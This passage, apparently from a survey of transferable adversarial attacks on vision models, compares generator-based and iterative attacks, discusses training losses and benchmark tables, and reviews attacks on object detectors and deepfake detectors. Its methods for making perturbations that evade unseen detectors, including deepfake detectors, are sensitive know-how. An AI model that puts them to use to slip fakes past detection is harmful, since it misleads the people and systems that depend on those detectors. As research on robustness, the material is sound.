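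If attacks get equal time, as Suya and colleagues recommend, the result for generators depends on whether the clock starts before or after training.

For targeted attacks, the time comparison is worse for generators if each target label needs its own. Training one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, with one pass each, would take about 74 days at the same rate. A 300-step iterative attack on 1,000 images takes about 25 minutes, whatever the targets. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* that one *conditional* generator, which receives the target label as an extra input, can cover several targets, but that its attacks get weaker as the number of targets grows.

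#### Why it might overfit less

A separate 224-by-224-pixel perturbation for every ImageNet training image would require about 193 billion values in total. A generator with, say, ten million weights has one weight for every 19,000 of those values. It can't store a separate solution for each image, so it has to learn rules that work across many images. Yang and colleagues contrast generators with iterative attacks partly on these grounds, citing the iterative approach's "potential risk of over-fitting to the training data and models".

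The argument holds for generalizing to new images, but transfer requires generalizing to new models. In the analogy by Lin and colleagues, the surrogate model plays the role of the training data, so a generator trained on a million photographs against one surrogate still has only one training example. More photographs help only if the surrogate's quirks vary from image to image and so cancel out. Quirks that recur on every image may become easier to exploit, because the generator has over a million chances to find them.

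### Generators with the same gap

Generators, like iterative attacks, can succeed more often on the surrogate than on unseen models. An earlier release of *TransferAttack*, the code library behind the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, included results for attacks whose surrogate was evidently ResNet-18.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | ViT | PiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (iterative) | 100% | 43% | 17% | 24% |
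| GE-ADVGAN (generator) | 98% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| LTP (generator) | 99% | 99% | 45% | 69% |

GE-ADVGAN transfers about as well as MI-FGSM to another ResNet and worse to the two transformers, so training over a dataset doesn't by itself prevent poor transfer. LTP is also a generator and transfers far better, so most of its advantage must come from something other than the number of training images, most likely its training objective.

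These figures come from finished generators, so they can't show whether the gap developed during training, as overfitting in the strict sense would require. A direct test would save the generator at intervals during training and measure how well each version attacks the surrogate and unseen models. If the generator overfits, its success on unseen models should peak while the surrogate's loss is still rising.

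A generator can also overfit to its *domain*, the kind of image in its training data. A network trained only on photographs of everyday objects may produce perturbations that depend on what such photographs contain, and fail on aerial images or drawings. Iterative attacks avoid this because they compute each perturbation on the image they attack. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, which introduced LTP in 2021, observed that generators were much faster than per-image attacks, but that nobody had systematically studied how they performed on a different architecture, dataset or task.

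### Changing what the generator learns from

#### Other domains and a relative loss

CDTP, a cross-domain attack from 2019, trains its generator on one kind of image, such as paintings or cartoons, and uses it on another, such as ImageNet photographs. If the perturbations still work, they can't depend much on the subject matter of the training images.

CDTP also changes the loss. Plain cross-entropy depends only on the surrogate's logits for the perturbed image, $z'$. The *relativistic* version uses the difference between these and the logits for the clean image, $z$:

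$$-\log\,\text{softmax}(z')_y \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\log\,\text{softmax}(z'-z)_y.$$

The difference matters because all the images in a batch update the same weights, and those with larger gradients have more influence. The table shows how strongly each loss responds to the correct label's logit at three stages of an attack. The example task has two labels, and the clean image's logits are 6 for the correct label and 2 for the wrong one.

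| Logits after perturbation (correct, wrong) | Cross-entropy | Relativistic |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 (no effect yet) | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 5, 4 (weakened) | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2, 6 (fooled) | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With cross-entropy, an image on which the attack already succeeds influences the generator's training about 55 times as much as one it hasn't affected, so most of the training goes into images that are already adversarial. The relativistic loss reduces the ratio to about two. The same problem arises when an ensemble attack averages its surrogates' losses. The imbalance between images would hardly matter in I-FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign and perturbs each image separately.

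#### Features instead of labels

LTP drops the surrogate's final output from the objective. It trains the generator to push the output $F$ of one of the surrogate's middle layers as far as possible from its value on the clean image:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\big[\,\text{distance}\big(F(x'),\,F(x)\big)\,\big],$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* argues that different architectures have middle-layer features in common. The final layers turn those features into one network's particular decisions, so an attack aimed at the middle should depend less on how that network decides. ILA uses a middle layer for a similar reason, but works on one image at a time. LTP's objective contains no label $y$, so the training images don't need labels.

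A middle layer can still have features peculiar to the surrogate, and the attacker has to choose which layer to use. LTP improves the guess about which parts of the surrogate resemble other models, but it still relies on a single surrogate.

#### Two discriminators

M3D, which stands for minimising maximum model discrepancy, makes the difference between models part of the objective. It is a targeted attack, so a low loss for the target label $t$ is good for the attacker. For any unseen model $f$,

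$$L(f(x'),t)\ \le\ L(f_s(x'),t)\ +\ \big|\,L(f(x'),t)-L(f_s(x'),t)\,\big|.$$

Ordinary generator training lowers only the first term on the right. The attacker can't compute the second, because it involves the unseen model. According to Wang and colleagues' theory for M3D, transfer likewise depends on the error on the surrogates and on the largest discrepancy between them. M3D therefore trains the generator against two discriminators and penalises perturbations on which they disagree.

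An ordinary ensemble attack also uses several networks, but it would accept a perturbation that makes one network classify the image as the target label very confidently and another only barely. M3D penalises that disagreement. The penalty is a good substitute for the unknown second term only if the two discriminators differ from each other in the ways that the unseen model differs from them. Two similar networks could produce matching outputs for a perturbation that would have no effect on a transformer.

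#### Separating frequencies

Yang and colleagues tried to handle unfamiliar domains and unfamiliar models together by splitting images into frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of brightness and colour, middle frequencies carry much of an object's shape, and high frequencies carry fine texture and noise. Drawing on research into domain generalisation, they treated the middle band as the most stable across domains.

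Their method, FACL-Attack, uses this split twice during training. Before an image reaches the generator, they add random noise and multiply its low and high frequencies by random factors close to 1, leaving the middle band's factor at 1. This makes the low and high frequencies less reliable as a guide for the generator. After the generator has produced an adversarial image, they split both it and the clean version into bands, pass each band through the surrogate up to a middle layer, and add this term to the loss, which the generator is trained to minimise:

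$$\text{sim}(z_m,\,z'_m)\;-\;\text{sim}(z_{lh},\,z'_{lh}).$$

Here $z_m$ and $z'_m$ are the clean and adversarial features from the middle band, $z_{lh}$ and $z'_{lh}$ are those from the low and high bands together, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. A perturbation that lowers the middle-band similarity to 0.2 and leaves the other at 0.9 scores −0.7. One that does the reverse scores +0.7, although it changes the features just as much. The generator therefore learns to change mainly the middle-band features.

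The team trained the generator on ImageNet with surrogates such as VGG-16, then tested it on ImageNet classifiers with other architectures and on classifiers for 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft types. The second test is unusually strict because the images, labels and networks are all new to the attack. They report better transfer than earlier generators in both settings. The extra steps apply only during training, so an attack still takes one forward pass.

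### Results in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks that they class as generation-based. Their default surrogate is ResNet-50. Most of their other tables list it, but the table for these attacks lists no surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Transformers (4) | Defences (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.6% | 99.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 79% | 53% |
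| CDTP | 97.1% | 99.2% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 61% | 54% |
| DSVA | 68.0% | 90.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 53% | 42% |
| DiffAttack | 92.3% | 51.3% | 30.7% | 47.1% | 42% | 44% |
| ADA | 71.7% | 89.4% | 18.1% | 39.5% | 32% | 25% |
| FAP | 87.0% | 68.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% | 27% | 37% |
| GE-ADVGAN | 68.1% | 90.1% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 24% | 51% |

Some of these attacks almost certainly used surrogates other than the default, ResNet-50. DSVA trains its generator on features from DINO and MAE, two methods for training vision transformers without labels, so ResNet-50 can't have been its only surrogate. ADA and GE-ADVGAN fool VGG-16 about 90% of the time but ResNet-50 only about 70%, which suggests they used another surrogate too, since an attack usually does best on its own. MTA and AGS, which used specially trained surrogates, are among the other attacks in the benchmark with a similar pattern. DiffAttack and FAP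 do best on ResNet-50, as expected if they used the default.

LTP's results on convolutional networks are too uniform to show which model was its surrogate. If it was ResNet-50 or another convolutional network, LTP's average success rate of 79% on transformers is impressive, but the rates range from 98% on Visformer and 94% on Swin to 70% on PiT and 54% on ViT. Visformer contains convolutional layers, and Swin relates patches mainly within small windows, so both may be closer to a convolutional network than ViT is. DSVA does slightly better than LTP on ViT, possibly because DSVA's features come from transformers.

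CDTP's success depended heavily on how its generator was trained. CDTP averaged 26% on the same four transformers in the earlier *TransferAttack* results and 61% in 2026, while LTP rose from 74% to 79%. Because a generator attack's results depend on the training run as well as the method, a single table row is weaker evidence about the method than it would be for I-FGSM.

#### Against iterative attacks

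Iterative attacks in the benchmark show that a generator is not necessary for good transfer from one surrogate. BSR, which averages gradients over rearranged images, reaches 77% on the transformers and 54% on the defences, almost the same as LTP. OPS reaches 95% and 82%. However, Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks from different categories can mislead, since an attacker can often combine them.

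P2FA is a closer comparison to LTP because it also disturbs the surrogate's middle-layer features, but it is an iterative attack that computes a separate perturbation for every image. It reaches 69% on the transformers and 49% on the defences, compared with 23% and 32% for MI-FGSM. Much of LTP's advantage over plain iterative attacks can therefore be achieved without training over a dataset. LTP's remaining ten-point lead on transformers could come from the shared weights, from details of the two objectives or from a different surrogate.

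LTP's score on the five defences also comes largely from two of them, HGD and NRP, which it fools 97% and 70% of the time. It fools the adversarially trained model only 41% of the time, compared with 40% for I-FGSM.

### Generators with a target

Researchers have made their largest claims for generators in targeted transfer. TTP (transferable targeted perturbations) trains one generator per target label. Besides pushing the surrogate's output towards the label, the generator learns to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images follow the same distribution as its outputs for real images from the target class, and to reproduce the pattern of similarities among those outputs. It also trains on augmented copies of the images.

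Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained TTP against a version of VGG-19 and found that a WideResNet assigned the target label to 32.63% of the perturbed images. That was four times the rate of the best earlier generator and 16 times that of an iterative attack. The second ratio is due as much to the weakness of the iterative attack as to TTP. Zhao and colleagues had shown that targeted attacks need far more steps than researchers used to give them.

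Naseer, Khan and colleagues qualify the result in notes published with their code. For both generators and iterative attacks, targeted transfer fell as the surrogate and the unseen model became less alike, for instance between ResNets of different depths. Training against several VGG networks together could give better transfer than training against any one of them. Both findings fit the view that a generator still learns the surrogate's quirks, even when it is trained to match a whole class of images.

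*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) argued that existing attacks did not capture the target class well enough, and trained its generator on the labels and features of that class. AIM, another targeted generator in the benchmark, uses the content of an extra image related to the target. The table compares AIM, TTP and M3D with L2T and two other iterative attacks: CFM, which mixes clean images' features into the adversarial image's features, and Everywhere, which attacks many regions of the image at once.

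| Attack | Type | Convolutional (3) | Transformers (4) | Defences (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | generator | 37% | 23% | 6% |
| TTP | generator | 52% | 25% | 12% |
| M3D | generator | 76% | 51% | 17% |
| CFM | iterative | 55% | 42% | 11% |
| Everywhere | iterative | 60% | 49% | 12% |
| L2T | iterative | 83% | 74% | 19% |

These averages are calculated from Wang and colleagues' success rates, and the benchmark again lists no surrogate for the generators. M3D roughly doubles TTP's success on transformers, which supports penalising disagreement between discriminators, although the two attacks may also differ in their surrogates. L2T still does much better than M3D on transformers. All six are nearly useless against four of the five defences, and their averages in the last column come almost entirely from success against HGD.

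#### A closer comparison at two budgets

Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same surrogate, ResNet-50, after improving the iterative attacks. Their method, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), starts from the result of an ordinary targeted attack:

1. Run the attack for 160 steps.
2. In one of the surrogate's middle layers, estimate which features support the target label and which support the original one. Averaging over randomly masked copies of the image makes the estimate depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities.
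3. Take a few more steps that strengthen the target's features and, with a fifth of the weight, weaken the original label's.
4. Average the images from these extra steps, giving each image 0.8 times the weight of the next one.

The last step averages the images from the extra steps. The idea comes from model training, where averaging a network's weights from several late stages often gives a network that generalises better. Zeng and colleagues observed that the extra steps tend to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss, so the average should be nearer its centre. All the images are within the budget, so a properly weighted average is too.

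With random targets, AaF raised the logit attack's average success rate on three unseen networks from 47% to 56%, while the same fine-tuning without averaging reached 52%. To compare AaF with generators, the team downloaded ten TTP generators, one for each of ten target labels, and trained C-GSP, a conditional generator, on the same ten labels. SH is an iterative attack that also suppresses other high-scoring labels. The table gives success rates on each unseen network at two budgets.

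| Budget | Attack | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | Logit with AaF | 2.7% | 44.8% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 8 levels | SH with AaF | 3.7% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 33.0% |
| 8 levels | TTP | 5.7% | 38.6% | 44.2% | 29.5% |
| 8 levels | C-GSP | 0.4% | 8.3% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| 16 levels | Logit with AaF | 23.2% | 78.8% | 75.2% | 59.1% |
| 16 levels | SH with AaF | 24.4% | 80.5% | 77.7% | 60.9% |
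| 16 levels | TTP | 39.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 64.9% |
| 16 levels | C-GSP | 30.1% | 67.5% | 57.0% | 51.5% |

At 16 levels, TTP has the highest average only because of its lead on Inception v3. SH with AaF is ahead by one or two points on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. The choice of surrogate also seems to matter most on Inception v3. In a separate test with random targets, replacing ResNet-50 with a slightly robust version raised the success rate of the logit attack with AaF from 19% to 34% on Inception v3. TTP's lead there may therefore reflect a weakness of the ordinary surrogate, which an iterative attacker can partly fix by using a slightly robust one.

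Halving the budget hurts the generators more. TTP keeps 45% of its average success, SH with AaF keeps 54%, and C-GSP keeps 12%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the generators' reliance on patterns that resemble the target object, which need a larger budget to be recognisable. Zhao and colleagues had also found traces of the target objects when they optimised images without a budget.

The comparison at 8 levels may be unfair to TTP. Its generators were downloaded already trained, and if they were trained for 16 levels, cutting their output down to 8 would discard part of a pattern designed for the larger budget. An iterative attack, by contrast, optimises for the budget it is given. Retraining the generators at 8 levels would show how much of the drop comes from this mismatch, but each new budget could require another training run.

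### Using a generative model without training one

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on many images but optimises each adversarial image separately. The model is the variational autoencoder (VAE) from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its encoder compresses an image into a much smaller code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The attack, LTA, changes the code so that the rebuilt image fools the surrogate. It takes 150 steps and averages over four randomly resized and cropped copies at each step, which requires 600 surrogate gradients per image.

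The decoder learned from a large and varied set of images, so small changes to the code usually produce smooth, coherent changes to the picture. LTA therefore can't easily produce the fine noise that pixel-based attacks tend to produce, which Shaar and colleagues argue exploits architecture-specific features. The decoder limits the perturbations much as a trained generator's weights do, but it wasn't trained against the surrogate, so it can't have learned the surrogate's quirks.

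With ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, LTA fooled ViT 71% of the time and Swin 91% of the time, and its success rate averaged 86.5% across four transformers. The best of the seven other attacks in the comparison averaged 72.8%. The comparison did not include OPS, which did better on the same four architectures in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

LTA also doesn't clip its images to the budget. It subtracts a penalty from the surrogate's loss instead:

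$$10 \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big(0,\ |x'_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Exceeding the budget by 4 levels at every pixel costs only $10 \times 4/255 \approx 0.16$, which a modest rise in the surrogate's loss would outweigh. The VAE also rebuilds images imperfectly, so some pixels change even before the attack begins. Because transfer rises steeply with the size of the perturbation, part of LTA's lead over clipped attacks may come from larger changes.

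It is also unclear how a perturbation's frequency affects transfer. Shaar and colleagues credit LTA's transfer to its low-frequency perturbations. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that low-frequency perturbations transfer less well between models, and designed their generator to work in the middle frequency band. TIM's results partly support each view, since smoothing the gradient helped against defences but hurt against transformers. A useful experiment would restrict one attack to each band in turn, keep the perturbations the same size, and test them on both kinds of network.

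## Object detectors and deepfake detectors

Attacks on detectors, like attacks on image classifiers, almost always succeed on the known model but succeed much less often on others. Detectors are also useful for studying the cause of this gap, because researchers have built sets of them that share, for example, a backbone or training data but differ in other ways.

### Object detectors

#### Two designs

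Most object detectors start with a *backbone*, a network that turns the image into a grid of features. It is often a classifier such as VGG-16 without its final layers. In a *region-proposal* detector, such as Faster R-CNN, a small network first proposes boxes that may contain an object. The detector then classifies each box and removes near-duplicates. A *single-pass* detector, such as SSD or YOLO, predicts the boxes and their labels from the features without a proposal stage.

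Researchers measure attacks on object detectors by the fall in *mean average precision* (mAP). This score rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and falls as it makes more false detections. It is averaged over the object classes, and a perfect detector scores 100%. A detection usually counts as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the true box by more than half.

#### An iterative attack on every proposal

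Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced an iterative attack called dense adversary generation (DAG). As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, it extends attacks on classifiers to models with many outputs per image. DAG gives every proposal a wrong label and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the proposals that the detector still labels correctly.
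2. Add up the gradients that lower the correct label's logit and raise the wrong label's logit on those proposals.
3. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is half a brightness level, and add it to the image.

The attack ends when no proposal has its correct label, or after 150 steps. On average it took 40 to 50.

Changing the image also changes the boxes a detector proposes, and the detector could still classify the new boxes correctly. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues kept about 3,000 proposed boxes per image instead of the usual 300, so that almost any new box would be close to one they had considered. The more proposals the attack covered, the further the detector's accuracy fell. A perturbation can thus overfit to particular boxes within a detector, as well as to the detector itself.

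The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. Two used VGG-16 as the backbone and two used ZFNet, an older and smaller network. For each backbone, one version was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and the other on the 2007 and 2012 photographs combined. The table gives each detector's mAP on 4,952 test images. It also includes R-FCN, a different region-proposal detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, which the attack never used.

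| Perturbation computed on | ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, both | VGG-16, 2007 | VGG-16, both | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 61.1% | 69.1% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| ZFNet, 2007 | 3.6% | 22.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| ZFNet, both | 13.1% | 2.0% | 64.6% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 56.4% | 59.3% | 5.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| VGG-16, both | 56.1% | 58.6% | 31.8% | 3.4% | 70.6% |
| Sum of the two "both" perturbations | 13.2% | 2.1% | 28.9% | 4.3% | 63.9% |

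Perturbations transferred well between detectors with the same backbone and hardly at all between detectors with different ones. When two ZFNet detectors were trained on entirely separate photographs, perturbations made against either one still cut the other's mAP roughly in half, so overlapping training data doesn't explain the transfer.

Transfer even depended more on sharing a backbone than on sharing a task. Xie and colleagues also attacked segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. On a smaller set of images, perturbations from a VGG-16 segmentation network lowered the VGG-16 object detector's mAP by about 13 points, while those from the ZFNet object detector lowered it by about 2 points.

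DAG's perturbations may have transferred poorly between backbones partly because they were very small. The attack stops as soon as it has fooled every proposal, so the root-mean-square change was less than one brightness level. Size can't explain why the same perturbation works on one backbone and not on another, but a larger perturbation might have worked on both, as happened with classifiers.

Xie and colleagues attacked R-FCN with perturbations from two backbones. The ZFNet perturbation alone lowered R-FCN's mAP by 4 points and the VGG-16 perturbation by 6, while their sum lowered it by 12. They also shuffled the rows and columns of the sum, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern, and the shuffled version barely changed R-FCN's mAP. They suggested that different backbones produce roughly perpendicular perturbations, so adding one hardly disturbs the other. Liu and colleagues had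 already found that the input gradients of different classifiers are roughly perpendicular.

#### A generator that aims at the backbone

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, trained a generator to attack both designs at once. They called it UEA, for unified and efficient adversary. They trained it against a Faster R-CNN detector on 5,011 PASCAL VOC photographs, with a loss that combines four parts:

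- A discriminator, as in an ordinary generative adversarial network, pushes the generator towards natural-looking results.
- A similarity term penalises the distance between the clean and perturbed images.
- DAG's loss pushes every confident proposal towards a wrong label.
- A feature loss disrupts the backbone's output.

The generator learns to minimise the feature loss, which is

$$\sum_m \big\|\,A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\,\big\|_2.$$

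Here $X_m$ holds the features of the perturbed image at layer $m$ of the backbone, $R_m$ is a fixed set of random features, and $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights $A_m$ are largest where many confident proposals overlap, so the loss pulls the features of likely objects towards random values and has little effect on most of the background. The loss doesn't depend on how the detector uses those features, so the attack should also affect a single-pass detector with a similar backbone.

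| Attack | mAP of Faster R-CNN | mAP of SSD | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 68% | – |
| DAG | 5% | 64% | 9.3 seconds |
| UEA | 5% | 20% | 0.01 seconds |

DAG and UEA both lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN, the detector the attacker had access to, by 65 points. On SSD, DAG lowered mAP by 4 points and UEA lowered it by 48.

The generator makes the attack fast, but apparently isn't what makes it transfer. When Wei and colleagues trained it without the feature loss, it still worked well on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD. This agrees with the results on classifiers, where generators transferred well only with a suitable training objective.

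The transfer is also less general than the two designs suggest, because both detectors used VGG-16 as the backbone. Wei and colleagues argue that UEA should work on most object detectors because most have a feature network, but they did not test it on a detector with a different one. DAG also had the shared backbone and still failed on SSD, so a shared backbone isn't enough if the attack targets only the proposals' labels. The comparison also doesn't match the size of the two attacks' perturbations. UEA penalizes size instead of setting a fixed cap, and the evidence that its changes are hard to see is a set of sample images.

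At the reported speeds, DAG would take almost 13 hours to perturb the 4,952 test images, and UEA would take 50 seconds plus the time to train the generator. The difference matters most for video, where an attacker may have to alter every frame. On video clips, UEA lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 43% to 3% and SSD's from 50% to 6%.

#### Later attacks

Some later attacks use a signal that object detectors have in common. Gu and colleagues describe one that follows the gradient of *objectness*, YOLOv3's score for whether a box contains any object. Others try to fool detectors that check whether the objects in a scene belong together. A car relabelled as a boat may look suspicious on a street, so the attack has to make the whole false scene consistent.

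In their review, Wang and colleagues link transfer between object detectors to information about objects' boundaries. Recent attacks also disturb an object's surroundings or use the layout of the whole image. Work on 3D detectors that combine several models has found that the weakest model limits the whole system's robustness. The review's benchmark covers only image classifiers, so it doesn't compare these attacks under equal conditions.

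### Deepfake detectors

#### Sixty detectors that differ in known ways

Two deepfake detectors may differ in their architecture, their training images and the weights they started from, so poor transfer between them could have any of these causes. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, by Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, separates the causes by training one detector for every combination of three properties:

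- The backbone was one of six: ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4, which are convolutional, or DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which are transformers.
- The *pretraining*, an earlier round of training that supplies the starting weights, was on either ImageNet or face recognition.
- The manipulated training images showed swapped faces, faces with altered expressions or movements, entirely synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four kinds.

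This gives 60 detectors. The team perturbed 2,000 manipulated images against each detector, using two attacks and a perturbation budget of 8 levels, then tested every perturbed image on the other 59.

One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness. It combined an iterative gradient attack, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and a random search that needs no gradients. The other, CW-EOT, averages over random transformations, here small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. It took 100 steps, using 10 transformed copies of the image at each step, for a total of 1,000 gradients per image.

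Both attacks worked with the detector's *margin*, which measures how far an image is from the decision threshold:

$$m(x) = \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the image is fake and $\tau$ is the probability above which the detector flags it. A negative margin means that the image passes as authentic. CW-EOT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\max\big(m(T(x+\delta)) + 1,\ 0\big)\big],$$

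which reaches zero only when the margin is −1 or lower under the transformations $T$. With a threshold of 0.5, that means a probability of being fake of at most 27%. AutoAttack only has to get the untransformed image past the threshold.

AutoAttack succeeded on 99.78% of images against the detector used to compute the perturbation, but on an average of 7.21% against the other detectors. For CW-EOT, the rates were 99.96% and 19.52%. These rates exclude errors on clean images.

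CW-EOT's 12-point lead suggests that averaging over transformations helps, as it did with classifiers. But CW-EOT also pushes images further past the threshold, which alone could improve transfer. Running it without the transformations would show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

#### What a source and a target need to share

Simple averages could mislead, because detectors that share one property may also share others. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that were alike in every other measured respect. To measure the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they might pair source detectors pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on swapped faces with target detectors pretrained on face recognition and then trained on edited faces. There are 36 such pairs, of which 6 share a backbone and 30 don't. The difference between the two groups' average success is one estimate,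 and the final figure averages 90 such differences.

| Shared property | Added success, AutoAttack | Added success, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Same training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Same family, different backbone | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

"Family" here means that both detectors are convolutional networks or both are transformers. All eight effects remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and leaving out any one backbone or training set did not change the overall pattern. For CW-EOT, the margins of error for pretraining and training data overlap, so their order is uncertain.

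The large effect of a shared backbone fits what Xie and colleagues found for object detectors. But the effect may partly come from shared weights, since backbones with the same pretraining presumably start from the same weights. That applies to 40 of the 90 comparisons. Reporting those 40 separately would show how much a shared design contributes without shared starting weights.

Every detector kept weaknesses related to the weights it started with, even after 51 further passes of training on real and manipulated faces had updated all of them. Detectors that different teams build from the same public pretrained network may therefore share weaknesses, even if the teams keep their training images private.

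These results support the explanation that transfer fails because models differ. However, gradient alignment at the clean image can't explain all of the results, because it is the same for both attacks, which depended most on different properties. Mamede and colleagues suggest that each attack exploits a different kind of similarity, although they did not measure gradients or internal features. Overfitting could also explain the pattern if each attack fit a different kind of quirk and related detectors shared those quirks. The team tested only finished perturbations, so they couldn't tell whether transfer fell as the attacks continued.

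How well an attack transferred depended more on the similarity between the source and target detectors than on the type of source. No group of detectors was reliably the better source. For example, transfer between transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly by direction, nor did transfer between detectors with the two kinds of pretraining.

The team trained each of the 60 combinations only once, so it is unclear how much the figures would change with another random start. Many of the detectors were also weak outside the manipulations they had trained on. On the mixed set of manipulations, a detector ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random authentic image about 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the fakes a target caught were probably close to its threshold and easy to push across it.

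#### The best of many attempts

Mamede and colleagues also calculated an *oracle* score to test whether an average success rate of 7% or 20% means that an unknown deepfake detector is fairly safe. This score counts an image as a success if any of its perturbed versions fools the target. The *strict oracle* leaves out every source that has the target's backbone or whose training data include all of the target's kinds of manipulation.

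| How success is counted | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the other 59 sources | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Oracle, any other source | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Strict oracle | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

The strict oracle's 64.48% is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with these sources and attacks, not the expected result of one blind attempt. Under its rules, a target trained on one kind of manipulation has 30 eligible sources, and a target trained on all four has 40. With two attacks, that makes 60 or 80 versions of each image. The oracle selects among them using the target's own response, which a blind attacker doesn't have.

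An oracle score can be high even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. If each of 60 versions had an independent 2% chance of fooling the target, at least one would do so for 70% of images. Real attempts are not independent, since an image that resists one version probably resists similar ones, but counting the best of many attempts still gives a much higher score than averaging them. A blind attacker limited to the strict oracle's sources would probably do worse than CW-EOT's average of 19.52%, because that average includes the more closely matched sources.

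The strict oracle also allows sources that share the target's pretraining, and half of its sources do. Shared pretraining was among the strongest influences on CW-EOT, so a rule that excluded these sources would probably lower the score considerably.

The oracle does show that different sources fool a target on different images, so poor transfer from any one source is weak evidence that the target is robust. Mamede and colleagues conclude that keeping a detector's design and training data secret doesn't protect it from an attacker who can test many versions against it.

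#### Averaging over transformations and larger perturbations

In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) had earlier tested four video detectors from the top three entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition. Each detector finds the face in a frame, crops and rescales it, classifies the result and combines the scores of many frames. Small differences in cropping and scaling can disrupt a perturbation before it reaches the classifier, so they compared a plain iterative attack with one that averages over shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the input.

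They tried to flip the label on 100 fake and 100 authentic videos, and counted only videos that the detector had originally judged correctly. Both attacks always fooled the detector they used. The table gives their average success on the other three detectors. It also gives the largest change to any pixel value in a frame, averaged over frames and converted to brightness levels.

| Surrogate | Plain: change | Plain: transfer | Averaged: change | Averaged: transfer |
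|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 (Selim) | 1.8 | 52% | 2.6 | 75% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (NTech Lab) | 3.3 | 70% | 4.6 | 83% |
| XceptionNet (Team WM) | 1.5 | 13% | 4.6 | 43% |
| EfficientNet-B3 (Team WM) | 1.3 | 20% | 2.0 | 43% |

Averaging raised transfer from every surrogate but also made the perturbations larger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean distortion was 0.0135 for the averaged attack and 0.0077 for the plain one, an increase of about 75%. Both attacks could change a pixel by up to 16 levels and stopped once they succeeded, but the averaged attack also had to succeed on the transformed copies.

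The larger perturbations probably explain some of the gain. The surrogates whose perturbations grew proportionally the most also gained the most transfer, with XceptionNet first and NTech Lab's network last. Four surrogates are too few to establish this, but continuing the plain attack until its perturbations were as large as the averaged attack's would be a simple control. Perturbation size may also help explain why perturbations from NTech Lab's detector transferred best. Neekhara and colleagues attribute this to the detector's greater robustness, which forces the attack to make larger changes.

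Transfer was again highest between detectors with the same backbone. Between the two that used EfficientNet-B7, the averaged attack succeeded 89% of the time in one direction and 99% in the other, even though the two detectors used different software to find faces. But the four detectors differed in several respects, so unlike the study of 60 detectors, this one can't isolate the backbone's effect.

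#### A benchmark where the iterative attack transfers better

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) found the opposite of the usual ranking of one-step and iterative attacks. DUMB is an existing framework that sorts attacks by whether the attacker's and defender's data sources, models and class balance match. They tested FGSM, PGD and FPBA on five detectors with a perturbation budget of 9 levels. FPBA is designed for deepfake detectors and also alters image frequencies.

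| Attack | Same model | Different model | Same model, other dataset | Different model, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

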